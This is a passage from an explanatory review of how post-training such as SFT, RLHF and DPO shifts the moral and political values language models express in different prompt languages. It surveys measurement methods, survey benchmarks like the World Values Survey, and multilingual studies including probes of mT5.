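# How post-training changes the values a language model expresses in different languages

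## Pretraining, post-training and the values tied to a language

Developers build a large language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a vast collection of web pages, books and code in many languages. Post-training covers all later training, which uses mostly English data to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Both stages affect the moral and political positions the model expresses. Researchers who study multilingual models want to know whether post-training shifts those positions equally in every language, makes them more alike across languages, or leaves differences between languages.

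The World Values Survey (WVS), a recurring survey of values in dozens of countries, asks people to rate how justifiable divorce is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). King's College London's *A growing liberalisation* (2023) compares 24 countries and counts answers from 8 to 10 as "justifiable". By that count, 79% of people in Sweden find divorce justifiable, compared with 14% in China and 7% in Indonesia.

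Suppose a researcher puts this question, in Swedish and in Indonesian, to a base model, which has had pretraining but no post-training. The base model continues the text. It gives every possible next word a probability, so the researcher can measure how much probability the high numbers get in each language. The researcher then asks the chat model that the same developer made from that base model, which together with the base model forms a matched pair. The chat model replies as an assistant and may avoid the question. When Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked an Anthropic chat model whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, it chose "Depends on the situation" and added that as an AI system it makes no moral judgments.

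A model's language gap is the difference between its answers to the same question in two prompt languages. Comparing the gaps of the two models in a matched pair shows what post-training did. "Values" here follows *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), which defines a model's value on a topic by the stances its answers take (support, neutral or oppose), averaged over many questions, without assuming that the model believes anything.

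### From base model to chat model

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. This raises the probability of those answers. The model still predicts text, but the text is now an assistant's replies.

Preference optimization usually follows. Raters compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the older method, developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores each answer so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater would pick. Reinforcement learning, commonly with the PPO algorithm, then trains the chat model to give higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the SFT version.

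*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this sequence to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. For the largest model, SFT and reinforcement learning together took under 2% of the computation used for pretraining.

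Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the chat model on the raters' choices directly, by minimizing this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log R_w - \log R_l)\big)\Big], \qquad R_w = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_w | x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_w | x)}, \qquad R_l = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y_l | x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_l | x)}$$

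Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the answer the rater preferred and $y_l$ the one the rater rejected. The probabilities $p_{\text{new}}$ come from the model in training, and $p_{\text{old}}$ from a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model. Each fraction divides the probability of an answer under the new model by its probability under the reference, so $\log R_w$ grows as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the reference, and $\log R_l$ does the same for the rejected answer. The constant $\beta$ controls how close training keeps the model to the reference. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, which represents the probability that a rater would choose $y_w$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the pairs.

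At the start of training the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the model being trained doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63. Training adjusts the model most strongly on pairs it still ranks the wrong way round.

The loss depends only on the contrast between the two answers. If both treat divorce as a private matter and differ only in clarity, the pair doesn't directly train the model to express a different view of divorce. The loss also has no term that refers to language. Training on an English pair changes the same weights that the model uses to write Swedish, and the effect on its Swedish answers depends on how the model is organized internally.

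### Who writes and rates the data

Ouyang and colleagues trained their models on the preferences of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, most comparisons went to only one contractor. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, nearly all of them in English. The contractors generally had to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge, though they sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions in a foreign language. A team like this will produce little training data in Indonesian, even if nobody intends to exclude the language.

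The pattern extends beyond one company. Durmus and colleagues report that the human feedback used to train Anthropic's model came mainly from North Americans writing in English. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) notes that many leading developers are American firms that typically employ American crowd workers to rate answers. Another model can also do the rating. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) tabulates the training of four chat models, three of which learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4. This passes on whatever preferences GPT-4 acquired in its own training. Developers also reuse one another's public datasets, so one English dataset can influence many models, although Ryan and colleagues found that some supposedly English datasets contain a fair amount of text in other languages.

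### How values attach to a language and pass between languages

Pretraining text often reflects the opinions of the people who wrote it. For example, Indonesian-language pages about marriage come mostly from Indonesians, so a model that predicts those pages well has to predict what their writers tend to approve of.

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. Models were also more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Because this cross-country comparison shows only a correlation, Waight and colleagues also studied China's media in detail to trace how state media influence models through training data.

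The link is looser for moral questions. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) took answers from OLMo-2-32B, a model with public training data, and searched that data for matching phrases. About 89% of the web documents matched to Chinese answers were in Chinese, and 85% of those matched to Spanish answers were in Spanish. These figures are weak evidence of where a view came from, because a search for Chinese phrases naturally finds Chinese pages. Stronger evidence is that the matches for English, Chinese, Hindi and Russian came mostly from the corresponding cultural region. But training on a region's text does not guarantee that a model will express that region's morals. The same paper found that in a different model, Qwen-3.5-27B, weighing consequences was the dominant form of moral reasoning in five of six languages, with Hindi the exception.

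One reason may be that a model processes all its languages with the same weights, and a sentence and its translation can produce similar activity inside it. An early hint was that InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages after almost entirely English training, though it often replied in English. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks in one language improved results in others, and for two Qwen models, training in Bengali gave the best results in Chinese. These findings concern skills, and values may not transfer between languages in the same way.

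In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested values directly, starting with a small Llama model that they had taught compassion for animals with 3,000 synthetic texts. They then fine-tuned one copy on general helpfulness data and another on programming data, all in English. On English questions about animals, the programming copy scored 32 percentage points higher than the helpfulness copy. On questions in other languages, it scored 26 points higher (48.6% against 22.9%), so most of the effect of English training carried over.

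A broader test of moral reasoning gave a different result. The programming copy scored 25.5 points higher than the helpfulness copy in English, but it had no lead across English, Malay and Hindi combined. Seawell and colleagues attribute much of this to Hindi. On the Hindi test, the programming copy replied in Hindi 60% of the time, compared with 23% for the helpfulness copy, and both copies scored lower when they replied in Hindi. A score in another language can therefore reflect a model's fluency as well as its values.

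Studies of models' internals also suggest that languages partly share what a model learns. *Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) used Chinese text to extract directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to Chinese social values. Adding these directions while the model answered in five other languages also moved those answers towards the same values. Some sharing exists before post-training. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) compared five matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and found that instruction tuning barely changed how far languages share the machinery for subject-verb agreement. Whether the same is true of moral views is an open question, since grammar is much simpler to share.

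The assistant character itself seems to be shared more fully between some languages than others. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) measured, in 31 languages, the internal direction that separates the chat model Qwen3-32B's normal assistant behaviour from role-play. Cosine similarity to the English direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was 0.911 for Spanish and 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate English measurements had a similarity of 0.969. Languages with more text on the web tended to have directions closer to the English one. If English post-training attaches values to the assistant character, those values might carry over more fully to Spanish than to Swahili, though Yoo and colleagues did not test this.

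### Languages, cultures and the surveys of both

A language is a poor label for a population because its speakers can hold very different values from one country to another. In surveys, the share of people who find divorce justifiable is 63% in the United Kingdom, 61% in Australia, 49% in Canada, 38% in the United States and 5% in Nigeria, where English is the official language. Among Spanish-speaking countries, the share is 58% in Spain and 30% in Mexico. Rystrøm and colleagues note that Portugal and Brazil also differ across a wide range of values. No single answer in English or Portuguese could therefore match the views of everyone who speaks the language.

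Studies differ in whether they tie a language to a country. Rystrøm and colleagues deliberately name no country when they ask questions in Portuguese, then see whose values the answers resemble. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) names the country in the prompt, splitting English into Great Britain, Kenya and the United States, and Spanish into Argentina, Colombia and Mexico. Only the first approach isolates the effect of the language.

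Most studies of cultural alignment, meaning how closely a model's answers match those of a surveyed population, rely on a few sources of human survey data. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart began the World Values Survey (WVS) in 1981. Its latest wave, from 2017 to 2022, covers 66 countries and regions with more than 1,000 respondents each, in over 50 languages, according to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025). *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) describes two dimensions that Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from ten WVS questions: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression values. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from 353 WVS questions and 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's international polls. It scores a model by how closely the probabilities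 it assigns to the answer options match the shares of a country's respondents who chose them. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, their model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede scored whole countries on dimensions such as individualism, acceptance of unequal power and avoidance of uncertainty, at first using surveys of IBM employees. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) applies his dimensions to models prompted in English and Chinese.

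### What post-training could do to a language gap

The possibilities are easy to compare in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. Zero means no preference. If a base model gives the answer that divorce is justifiable a probability of 50% in Swedish and 20% in Indonesian, its log-odds are 0 and about −1.4, a language gap of 1.4. The numbers below are invented, and in each case post-training raises the Swedish log-odds by 1.

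| Outcome | Swedish | Indonesian | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0 | −1.4 | 1.4 |
| Uniform shift | 1.0 | −0.4 | 1.4 |
| Flattening | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| New difference | 1.0 | −1.4 | 2.4 |

A uniform shift changes the values expressed in both languages equally, so the gap between them stays the same, while flattening shrinks it. If English training changes the values a model expresses in Swedish but not in Indonesian, post-training adds a difference that the base model didn't have. Any gap left in the chat model is a residual difference, whatever its origin. Testing only the chat model cannot show how much of that gap came from the base model.

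Whether the differences between languages appear to shrink also depends on the scale. A uniform shift of 3 in log-odds would raise the two answers to 95% and 83%. The gap would fall from 30 percentage points to 12, which would look like flattening, although the gap in log-odds had not changed.

There are grounds to expect each of these outcomes. Some developers deliberately train models to answer alike in every language, and *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) warns that doing so too strictly could erase legitimate cultural differences. Ordinary post-training also narrows the range of answers. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models play WVS respondents from twelve countries and found that SFT cut the spread of their answers from 1.22 times the human spread to 0.59 times. However, this is a loss of variety within countries, and the gaps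 between prompt languages could remain. Yoo and colleagues suggest that post-training may create new differences where languages receive different amounts or kinds of conversational data, but they could not check this without access to that data.

Rystrøm and colleagues predicted that if pretraining has more influence than English post-training, a model asked in Danish should give answers that resemble Danish opinion, even though Danish makes up a small part of its training text. If English post-training has more influence, the answers should lean towards American opinion. Danish and Dutch suit this comparison because each is spoken mainly in one country, although Dutch is also spoken in Belgium, so it is fairly clear whose values count as local.

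The prediction is clear but hard to test on finished chat models. Rystrøm and colleagues used such models and found no consistent link between a model's skill in a language and its cultural alignment. Most pretraining text is also English, so an American-sounding answer in Danish could come from either stage. In their survey data, most of the correlations between the countries' values lie between 0.7 and 0.95, which also makes it hard to tell a Danish profile from an American one. A matched pair of base and chat models helps with the first problem, because the base model's answers in Danish show which values it expressed before post-training.

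## How values are measured in base and chat models

Comparing a base model with the chat model trained from it shows the effect of post-training only if the same measurement works on both. This is hard because base models continue text, while chat models reply to it. Researchers use four main methods, two based on the probabilities the model assigns to text and two that classify the text it writes.

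### Reading probabilities

A fill-in-the-blank probe gives the model a sentence such as "Divorce is ___" and compares the probabilities of two words that could fill the gap, such as "justifiable" and "unjustifiable". The log-odds of the two words measure the model's leaning in the language of the sentence. Models trained to fill gaps can use the words on both sides. For a model that only predicts the next word, the researcher has to put the gap at the end.

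The task resembles pretraining, so it suits base models well. It also works on chat models, but it may miss part of the effect of post-training because it doesn't use the question-and-reply format in which those models were trained to answer. Word choice can also affect the results. "Justifiable" may be an everyday word in one language and a legal term in another, and a model tends to give a rare word a low probability whatever view of divorce it expresses.

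Many answers run to several tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes. Researchers can then score the whole answer by its perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, turn the perplexities of the options into a distribution:

$$p_i = \frac{1/\text{ppl}_i}{\sum_j 1/\text{ppl}_j}$$

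One method weights each answer option by the mean probability of its tokens, so an option with a mean of 0.4 gets twice the weight of one with a mean of 0.2. Because the method uses a mean, length alone does not lower an answer's score. It works on base models because it doesn't require a model to follow instructions.

In a forced choice, the researcher labels the options with letters, ends the prompt with "Answer:" and reads the probability of each letter as the next token. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1 gives the model's answer distribution. If "A" has a probability of 0.30, "B" 0.10 and all other tokens 0.60, the researcher ignores the 0.60 and rescales the first two to 0.75 and 0.25, which gives log-odds of 1.1 for "A" over "B".

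A base model can take this test, but the letters labelling the options influence its answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put 25 questions from a large US census survey to 43 base and chat models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. All the models favoured whichever option was labelled "A", and those with a few billion parameters or fewer did so most strongly. When the answers were averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly across the options on every question. For example, most Americans answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year, but the base models' answers were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no".

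These questions concern facts such as sex and income, which don't apply to a model. However, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related pattern with opinion surveys, including the WVS: models looked closest to the populations whose own answers were most evenly spread. Suppose a base model splits 50–50 in every language on whether divorce is justifiable. It will match Americans, who are divided on the question, better than Indonesians, few of whom find divorce justifiable, even if it has not learned American values. The models in this study are now old, and newer base models may handle the format better.

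### Classifying text

Rystrøm and colleagues ask a model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to write their responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labels each response as for, against or neither, and the balance of "for" and "against" gives the model's score on that topic. They collected 300 replies for each model and language, but only 111 to 299 were usable because some replies lacked the survey format or came in the wrong language.

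This method avoids asking the assistant for its own opinion, which chat models often decline to give. But it may measure what a model has learned about public opinion more than the values it would express when giving advice. The method also depends on following an instruction, so it doesn't transfer directly to base models. Even some chat models failed to follow the instruction. Rystrøm and colleagues dropped Llama and Mistral models after early trials because those models ignored the format or always answered in English. A researcher could give a base model the opening lines of an article about a street survey and let it continue, but then the base and chat models would be answering different prompts.

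The remaining method is to ask the model an open question and classify the stance of its reply. *Value Drifts* uses this method, which is the closest to how people use a chat model. A base model is harder to test this way, since it may continue a question with more questions or write a forum thread in which several people disagree. The classifier can also make mistakes, possibly more in some languages than in others.

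Both text methods need many samples. Shen and colleagues calculate that an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at a common setting. A small sample can therefore miss a minority position in one language and make the model's answers look more uniform than they are.

### Turning answers into scores

To compare a model with a country's survey respondents, most studies start from two distributions over the answer options, $p$ for the model and $q$ for the respondents. With $m$ as the midpoint between them, the agreement score is:

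$$m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q), \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)=\sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \text{JS}(p,q), \qquad \text{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common. The study then averages the agreement over all questions.

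Some papers instead use the square root of the JS divergence, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) sets out in full. If a model splits 90–10 and a population splits 50–50, agreement is 0.85 with the divergence and 0.62 with the distance. Durmus and colleagues use the distance. Ryan and colleagues follow their method but write "divergence", so the two sets of scores can't be safely compared without checking the code.

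Neither version accounts for the order of the options. If every respondent chooses "agree", a model that always answers "strongly agree" scores as badly as one that always answers "strongly disagree". *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far along the scale, to make the two distributions match. Dividing this distance by $N-1$, where $N$ is the number of options, and subtracting the result from 1 gives an agreement score between 0 and 1.

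Rank correlation asks whether a model puts topics in the same order as a population does. Rystrøm and colleagues use Spearman's version, which without ties is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of topics and $d_i$ is the difference between topic $i$'s rank in the model's answers and its rank in the survey. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The correlation depends only on the order of the topics, so if post-training made a model more permissive in Danish by the same log-odds on every topic, its rank correlation with Danish opinion would not change.

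Measures of spread compare the languages with one another and need no human data. For one question asked in $L$ languages, with answers $x_1,\dots,x_L$ and mean $\bar{x}$, the usual choices are:

$$\text{range} = \max_l x_l - \min_l x_l, \qquad \text{SD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}(x_l-\bar{x})^2}$$

A model's score for agreement with surveys doesn't show how well it distinguishes between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' outputs for different countries were close together, near the middle of almost every cultural dimension. Such a model can agree moderately well with many countries' survey results while giving nearly the same answers for each country.

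### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A base model gives "justifiable" a probability of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60 in languages A, B and C, which correspond to log-odds of −0.20, 0 and 0.41. Among the speakers of these languages, 40%, 50% and 65% hold that view. The table shows three things post-training might do: add 2 to the log-odds in every language, reverse the order of the languages, or multiply all the log-odds by 3.

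| Case | A | B | C | Average | Range in points | Range in log-odds | Rank correlation with speakers | Mean distance from speakers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 15 | 0.61 | 1 | 3 |
| Uniform shift | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 6 | 0.61 | 1 | 37 |
| Reversed order | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 15 | 0.61 | −1 | 13 |
| Sharpening | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 42 | 1.82 | 1 | 6 |

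In the uniform shift, the range falls from 15 points to 6 because probabilities bunch together as they approach 1, and this again looks like flattening. The languages are still in exactly the same order as their speakers, but the model's answers are now 37 points away from the speakers' on average.

When the order of the languages reverses, the average and both ranges stay the same. Researchers who reported only those figures would conclude that post-training had changed nothing, even though the model now gives its most permissive answer in the language whose speakers are least permissive.

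Sharpening is also a realistic worry. Durmus and colleagues note that models trained on human feedback tend to spread probability less evenly over the options than pretrained models do. This can widen the gaps between languages on both scales without changing which side of the question the model favors in any language.

Studies should report the spread, the average and the match with speakers' values separately, and state whether they use probabilities or log-odds. Log-odds are better for detecting a uniform shift, but they magnify differences near probabilities of 0 and 1. For example, 0.98 and 0.995 differ by 1.4 in log-odds but by only 1.5 percentage points, which a user would hardly notice.

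Neither measure helps when answers are too close to the end of the scale. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve chat models ten WVS questions in English. Four consistently rated the justifiability of homosexuality at 10, the highest score. If a model did this in every language, its ratings would show no language gap even if its underlying leanings differed between languages.

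### Missing answers

A forced choice measures a preference only if the model puts reasonable probability on the options. Bladon and Bent (2026) checked this in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, where they asked seven matched pairs of base and chat models to judge disputes between two countries. In six of the base models, the options "A" and "B" together had a probability of at least 0.99. In the base version of Mistral, they had 0.0004, so any preference calculated from them reflects only a tiny part of the model's distribution.

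In Mistral's chat model, the two answer letters had a combined probability of 0.09 in English, 0.60 in French and 0.58 in Chinese. Comparing its English and French answers therefore means comparing a small part of one distribution with most of another. Bladon and Bent had to supply a fixed opening token before they could read the answers of two other chat models, GLM and Yi.

Even a total near 1 shows only that the model recognizes the format. As Bladon and Bent acknowledge, a base model that looks neutral may have leanings that the forced choice doesn't reveal. Post-training would then seem to create a gap between languages that already existed and had only become visible. This is a serious problem for any study that compares matched base and chat models, even when the chat model is well behaved.

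First-token probabilities are generally an unreliable way to measure chat models' answers. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that they badly misrepresent the answers these models write out, and warns about sensitive topics, where refusals are likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers are also more consistent when the prompt changes. Both papers recommend reading the text, but base models often produce no usable text answer. Researchers must then either use the less reliable first-token method on both models or read written answers from the chat model alone.

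Refusals are another source of missing data. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, Llama 3.1 8B declined to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, never answered the question about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad leave such cases out. Shen and colleagues divide a missing answer equally among the options, which pulls the result towards the middle. If a model refuses more often in one language than in another, dividing missing answers this way can make the difference in refusals look like a difference in values.

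### Forced and free answers

In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) tested how much the answer format changes the result. They told five chat models to answer as a married, well-educated 52-year-old man from Germany, Bangladesh or the United States, and asked them ten WVS questions in four formats. The models chose from the original scale, chose from the reversed scale, took a clear stance on a statement, or commented on it freely. GPT-4o converted the written replies into scale answers, and its conversions agreed with those of human reviewers about 96% of the time in a sample of 200.

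In English, one of the two written formats matched the survey best in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country, with near misses counted as partly correct. For Germany, switching from the original scale to free comments raised Llama 3.3's match from 57% to 75% but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 89% to 75%. Reversing the scale alone lowered GPT-4o's match with Bangladesh from 85% to 62%.

Kabir and colleagues conclude that less constrained questions reveal stronger cultural alignment, but their data support only the narrower conclusion that results differ between formats. The study used only ten questions, and the written formats also changed what the models had to answer. For example, "How justifiable do you think abortion is?" became the statement "Abortion is always justifiable."

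Bladon and Bent let their seven chat models write a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing between the same two options. Six of the seven leaned the same way on China with reasoning as they had without it, and the seventh was close to neutral both times. The strength of the preference changed much more. Gemma's leaning against China grew from 1.0 to 4.7 log-odds, while Qwen's leaning towards China shrank from 2.9 to 0.8.

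Survey answers may also poorly predict how a model would advise someone. To go with the survey questions, Shen and colleagues wrote everyday scenarios, such as deciding whether to take elderly parents into the family home, and had models rate the possible actions. The ratings correlated only weakly with the values the models had expressed on the survey, however the researchers measured those values.

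### Answer order, wording and the neutral option

The best-known criticism of these surveys is *Randomness, Not Representation*, by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025). They gave five leading chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that had answers from 15 countries. They then reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

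A second experiment measured values through the models' decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters into 600 pairs that expressed opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the models rated which applicant they preferred. Asking the models for reasons before the rating clearly shifted their preferences on three of the six value dimensions, but made almost no difference on another, the acceptance of unequal power.

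Khan and colleagues also asked the models to answer as people from particular countries would. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. An optimized prompt reduced the ratio to 1.94, so a country's answers were still closer, on average, to another country's than to a model's.

In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues retested a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. With four options and no neutral one, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. When it could also answer "No preference", it did so in every comparison. Including a neutral option can therefore change a study's main finding. GPT-4o may still have preferences between countries, since a neutral option can hide a weak leaning just as a forced choice can exaggerate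 one.

It is less clear how much of this applies to language gaps, because Khan and colleagues tested no base models and did not compare prompt languages. If reversing the options moves the answers equally in Swedish and Indonesian, the effect cancels out when researchers subtract one language's score from the other's. The bias distorts the comparison if it is stronger in one language or if post-training changes it. Averaging over answer orders in every language, for both models in a pair, is an easy safeguard.

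Later work has mostly extended the criticism. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites this criticism, along with the findings of Shen and colleagues, as evidence that current tests are brittle. Khan and colleagues say their results do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. They recommend that researchers preregister their designs and try to disprove their own findings.

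### Separating language gaps from noise and translation

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to separate the sources of instability that Khan and colleagues had treated together. For each model $m$ and question $q$, they calculate a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The variation in a model's own answers can be compared with the variation between models as a ratio. The numerator is the standard deviation of the answers over repeated runs of one prompt plus the standard deviation over 30 rewordings. The denominator is the standard deviation between the average answers of the twelve models. When the ratio is above 1, a single test can't reliably tell a model apart from the rest. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 cases in which the model gave enough answers. A friendlier or more combative prompt moved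 one model by 2.4 units on a two-dimensional map of cultural values, about as far as some countries are from each other.

Every model that could be placed on the map fell in the half associated with self-expression, as in earlier studies, but the models' exact positions were much less trustworthy. The ratio's denominator, labeled culture, is only the spread between the chosen models, so a group of similar models would make the noise look worse. For multilingual research, the spread between prompt languages would be a more useful denominator.

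How a researcher generates a model's answers can matter just as much. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four chat models with World Values Survey respondents, using 143 questions in English, German and Czech. The mean squared difference between two countries' answers ranged from 0.009, for the United States and the United Kingdom, to 0.069, for Germany and Iran. When Mistral reasoned before answering, its difference from US respondents was 0.022 with sampled replies and 0.188 when it always took the most probable next token. The smaller difference could be mistaken for that of another Western country, while the larger is almost three times the difference between Germany and Iran.

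Averages can also hide an unnatural pattern of answers. In human surveys, certain opinions tend to go together, such as wanting a larger role for religion and wanting mothers of young children to stay at home. Libovický found that in the setting where Mistral's average answers were closest to Americans', the links between its answers differed from those in the American data more than any two of the countries differed from each other. Libovický recommends dozens of samples per question and several measures. Repeated sampling matters most outside English, where Rystrøm and colleagues found models especially inconsistent.

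Taking more samples does not remove translation errors, because a mistranslated question biases every sample in the same way. Studies vary in how carefully they guard against this. Kabir and colleagues took the German and Bengali questions from the official survey websites. Libovický had native speakers correct machine translations against the official versions. Durmus and colleagues had the tested model translate the questions, and native speakers checked the results. Bladon and Bent used Claude instead of professional translators, and warn that its choices of idiom and tone could be mistaken for the differences they were looking for.

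They did not measure the size of that effect, but small changes in wording can matter even within English. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of "How important is God", the median noise-to-signal ratio for that question rose from 0.95 to 1.45. Using several independent translations of each question would show how much of a language gap depends on the translator.

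## mT5 probed in thirteen languages before and after further training

Researchers first measured values across many languages in small models trained only to predict missing text. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) rewrote more than 200 WVS questions as fill-in-the-blank probes. One reads "Having the army rule is very ___", and the score is the log-odds between "good" and "bad". They ran the probes on mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, which each cover about 100 languages. They chose thirteen languages each associated mainly with one country, to compare Romanian answers with Romania's survey results, Urdu answers with Pakistan's, and so on.

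On the WVS probes, the models' answers differed significantly between 42% of the language pairs in XLM-R, 46% in XLM and 51% in mBERT. But these differences didn't match those between the countries' survey results. Arora and colleagues ranked the thirteen countries by survey results and by each model's scores in eleven categories, such as migration or religious values, and found no significant correlation. The highest was 0.50, for mBERT on science and technology, and the lowest was −0.38, for XLM-R on social capital. With only thirteen countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the test could have missed a modest match. The models also disagreed with one another. On religious values, XLM's ranking of the countries had a correlation of only 0.09 with mBERT's, although both models learned from Wikipedia.

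The scoring method also mattered. On ethical values, mBERT's correlation with the survey was 0.04 when the score used both words and 0.63 when it used only the word for the low end of the scale. With only that word, a model that followed the survey should have a negative correlation.

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) found that some apparent differences in values between languages in these old models likely come from misunderstood words. They used XLM-R, further trained to compare sentences, to give sentences in five languages a moral score from roughly −1 (bad) to 1 (good). The English "Pure poison" scored −0.69, but its German equivalent, "Pures Gift", scored 0.65, probably because the German word for poison looks like the English "gift". A model trained only on German gave the German phrase −0.61. The researchers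 also inspected hundreds of translated film subtitles with large gaps in score and attributed the very large gaps mainly to model errors.

Their results also suggest that pretraining itself may make scores in some languages more similar. English and German scores correlated at 0.95 within XLM-R, compared with 0.89 between separate English and German models. Chinese scores were also closer to English ones in XLM-R, but Arabic and Czech scores were not. In a version of XLM-R trained to represent a sentence and its translation similarly, scores in all five languages were so similar that hardly any cultural difference remained.

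### Further training on scripture, news and Wikipedia

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, used 237 of the WVS probes, in the same thirteen languages, to study how further training affects a model's answers. They tested mT5, a multilingual Google model trained to restore missing stretches of text, in versions with 0.3, 0.58 and 1.2 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues had translated the probes with Google Translate, though Choenni and colleagues describe the translations as professional. Native speakers rated a sample in six languages at an average of 4.73 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, with Bengali lowest at 4.04.

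Choenni and colleagues compare languages by building a "cultural profile" for each, a list of 237 numbers. Each number is the rescaled probability the model gives to the first of two answers to a question. A country's profile contains the share of respondents who chose the same side of each question, after merging answers such as "very important" and "important". The rank correlation between the two lists shows whether the model and the population lean the same way on the same questions. Before further training, every size of mT5 correlated poorly with the surveys, as the older models did.

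Choenni and colleagues then trained copies of the model further, using the same gap-filling task as in pretraining. The text came from Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran, in Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian. The sentences were translations of one another, so the content was the same in each language. The researchers also used English news from the New Yorker, Reuters and Fox News. Each copy trained on 2,000 sentences, or on 10,000 in a larger run with the religious texts.

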